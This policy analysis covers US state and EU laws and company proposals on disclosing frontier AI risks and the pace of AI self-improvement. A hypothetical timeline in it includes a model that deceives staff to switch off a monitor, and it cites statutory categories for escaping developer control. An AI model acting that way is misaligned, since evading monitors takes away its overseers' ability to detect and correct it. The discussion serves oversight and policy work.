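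An evaluator's right to publish matters even more than its access. Under METR's assessment of Anthropic, an embedded evaluator could learn on the first day that a model had crossed an agreed limit and be unable to publish the evidence. Companies could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts that the evaluator may always publish, such as when staff gained access to each model, how the model scored on a common test, and whether it has crossed a limit. Publishing these facts would not show rivals how to build the model or criminals how to use it.

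## What the law requires developers to disclose

An evaluator's right to publish currently depends on its agreement with the developer, and most of what outsiders learn about internal models depends on such agreements too. Since January 2026, however, California has required the largest developers to publish certain facts when they release a model, and to tell the state about some risks from models that only their staff use. These requirements concern catastrophic risk, and neither they nor the newer laws in New York and Illinois require developers to report how fast their models are improving.

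### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any training after pretraining. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

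A risk is catastrophic under the law if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law counts only a few ways of contributing, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle these risks. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires the framework to include the thresholds a company uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Companies must update it every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to LexBlog.

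When a developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a transparency report giving the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), an ordinary system card can satisfy this duty. The report does not have to include benchmark scores, the date training ended or the date the developer's staff first used the model.

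A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including unreleased ones. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators removed a requirement in an earlier version of the bill to make these assessments public, made the summaries confidential, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower penalty is less than 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue.

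Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incident categories listed in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) require actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public records laws, but the office will publish anonymised information about incidents once a year, starting in 2027.

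Companies may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to A&O Shearman, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These terms are stricter than the ones METR accepted from Anthropic. But the statute's limits on redaction apply only to what companies are required to publish, and very little of that is about the pace of progress.

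The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. According to the text in Counsel Stack, the ban also covers a large developer's statements about following its own framework. If a company's framework under SB 53 includes a threshold like Anthropic's, a doubling of the pace of progress, the company could break the law by misleading the public about how it applies that threshold. A company that leaves pace out of its framework doesn't run this risk.

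### One unreleased model under these rules

Suppose a large developer in California sends the state its summaries at the end of each quarter. The developer starts using a new model internally on 10 April and releases it on 1 November.

| Date | What happens | What the state learns | What the public and rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Staff start using the model | Nothing | Nothing |
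| 30 June | A quarterly summary is due | The company's view of the risks from internal use | Nothing |
| 12 August | The model deceives staff to switch off a monitor during ordinary work, which increases catastrophic risk | The incident, by 27 August | Nothing |
| 30 September | The next summary is due | Any new risk assessment | Nothing |
| 1 November | The company releases the model | The transparency report | The transparency report |
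| The next year | The state publishes its report on incidents | | That such an incident happened, without the company's name |

The state first learns of the model 81 days after staff start using it, and the public learns of it after nearly seven months. If the company decided to keep the model for itself, it would never have to publish a transparency report. Rivals are entitled to the same information as the public, though they may learn more from employees who change jobs.

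Even the state might not learn much about a new internal model. The company has to summarise its assessments, but if it assesses all its internal models together, the summary need not single out the new one. If the new model had doubled the speed of research but the company considered the danger low, the company could report the low risk without mentioning the doubling. Anthropic has told the public more about its internal models in voluntary risk reports than SB 53 requires.

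The August incident is reportable because the model deceived its developer during normal work. The statute excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company that injured nobody might not be reportable unless the model also deceived its developer during normal work.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

According to DLA Piper (2026), all three state laws require developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to send state officials catastrophic risk assessments and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although developers have had to register with the state since November.

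Illinois goes further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework must address internal use (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so an auditor may see how a company manages unreleased models. But a company could pass its audit however quickly its models improved, because the auditor only checks compliance.

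Illinois also wants the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This would help outsiders combine many companies' reports into one dataset, though only for released models.

Sources disagree about when the Illinois law takes effect. Cooley (2026) gives 1 January 2028 for the whole law, while a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives 1 January 2027 for the requirement that companies file a statement of their ownership and contacts. On either account, developers had no duties under the law in December 2026.

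The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies place on the European market. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model while it is still in training. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that intended to keep a model entirely for its own research could argue that these duties didn't apply.

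A voluntary code of practice, which several American companies have signed, sets out how developers can comply. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model and its risks by the time they release it. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

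| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Registration only | No | Yes |
| Main public report | At release | At release | At release | A summary, if necessary |
| Who hears about risks from internal models | The state, usually every three months | The state | The state, and an auditor from 2028 | The AI Office, mainly for models headed to market |
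| Requires a measure of pace | No | No | No | No, but the code requires a forecast |

Of the disclosures these rules require, the forecast in the last row comes closest to showing the pace of progress. Under the code, companies sort dangerous capabilities into risk tiers, and each must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached. Comparing two such estimates can reveal a change of pace. If a company expected in January to reach the next tier in 18 months, and in July expects to reach it in three months, its expected date has moved up by nine months. The company could also have changed its mind about how hard the tier is to reach, so the AI Office would need to know the reasons for the new estimate. Other outsiders may never see either estimate.

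### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord also advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

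Under the accord, a company's directors could learn more while the public learns nothing, because outsiders see an auditor's findings only if someone publishes them. Eight days before the signing, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common ways to report incidents. No reporting standard based on the accord seems to have appeared by early December.

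### OpenAI's proposal to make reporting compulsory

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI proposed that federal law directly cover progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would develop ways to measure this progress. Developers would give CAISI their own measurements, and independent assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. CAISI would use the results to advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping up, but it would have no power to block a release.

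Under the June plan, the public would have seen less than the government. Companies would have published reports on how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, with redactions for security and trade secrets, while the measurements themselves would have gone to CAISI. A company could therefore have described its method in full and still kept every result from the public. OpenAI later asked for more disclosure. In September it wanted companies to track their progress publicly, and in November it called for a legal duty to publish the indicators.

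The plan depends on institutions that aren't ready yet. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that the obligations OpenAI listed have to be met in order and depend on prerequisites it didn't state. For example, assessors can't check a measurement until CAISI has agreed on a method, and CAISI can't do that without staff and money. OpenAI did propose building up CAISI before giving it major new duties. But if companies had to wait for an official method, the first reports could arrive years after the acceleration they were supposed to reveal.

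OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Its plan would require companies to report critical incidents involving "deployed models", while California also requires reports of incidents involving unreleased models. If Congress took "deployed" to mean released, companies would no longer have to report some incidents that they must now report to California. The periodic assessments in OpenAI's plan would cover powerful internal models, but an assessor who visits twice a year may hear about an incident months late.

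### Anthropic's position

Anthropic has backed the state transparency laws but concluded in June that they were no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that governments needed a larger role, and that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators regular access, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds California uses to define catastrophic risk.

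A proposal in Amodei's November essay would close a gap in California's law. He wants companies to assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In the example above, the company would have had to finish an assessment before 10 April. His five principles also include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but Common Dreams' summary doesn't mention a duty to publish a measure of the pace of progress.

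A regulator would still need some of the same information to enforce those rules, including when staff began using each model. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish figures like its automation index, so the companies' main disagreement about disclosure is whether the law should require it.

### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Developers already object to how much SB 53 makes them disclose. Martinez (2025) argues that the law puts trade secrets at risk and could expose companies to breach-of-contract claims, because they often build and test models with other firms' information. She notes that the right to redact covers only published documents, not what developers send to the state. California's confidentiality rules partly address this objection, though information held by a government office can still be leaked or stolen.

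A law requiring companies to report their pace of progress would give them more reason to withhold information, because figures such as algorithmic efficiency are more useful to rivals than a list of supported languages. If Congress copied SB 53's redaction clause, a company could claim that its algorithmic efficiency was a trade secret and remove the number the law was meant to disclose. To prevent that, the law could forbid companies to redact the few facts that an embedded evaluator should always be free to publish, such as the dates when staff got access to a model.

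Companies could also change their behaviour to improve the numbers. If regulators reviewed any developer whose AI leads more than half of its research, a company at 55% could tell staff to make one extra decision in a tenth of the tasks that its AI leads. Those tasks would drop from AL4 to AL3, and the share would fall to 49.5% with hardly any change in the work. A company preparing to sell shares might instead exaggerate its automation.

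Reporting dates are easy to exploit too. If companies report their best internal model on the last day of each quarter, they can give staff access to a new model the next morning and keep it secret for three months. Requiring the date of access as well would at least expose this afterwards. Combining several metrics would also help, since it is harder to manipulate an automation share, a score on a secret test and a measure of computing power at once.

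The cost of reporting should matter less for the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already collect much of this data, so they would mostly pay for checks and legal review. A reporting team that cost $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue at a company that earned $500 million, and 0.01% at one that earned $50 billion. Good measures are still difficult to build. In September, OpenAI wrote that the amount of code its teams produce is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that measures closer to real research progress are "complex to develop and validate". A law that named specific measures now might make the easy ones the lasting standard.

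### Bills and other proposals

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no bill that would require developers to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has praised work on a federal framework by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and wrote in September that several serious safety proposals were taking shape in Congress. Outside the companies, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has come closest to OpenAI's idea. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) called for giving the federal government visibility into the models companies use internally and the growing automation of AI research.

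In California, State Senator Josh Becker has proposed the Frontier AI Safety Act, which would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, report the amount publicly and have it independently verified (KALW, *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, 2026). The bill would produce regular public figures on safety research, but they would not measure the pace of progress. They would also depend heavily on how safety research is defined, as Anthropic's own figures on computing power did.

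Other lawmakers want to ban some kinds of AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI to help build its successors, so a court would need to know how much help Khanna's ban allows. The ban would therefore require an official measure of self-improvement, even if it didn't require companies to publish one.
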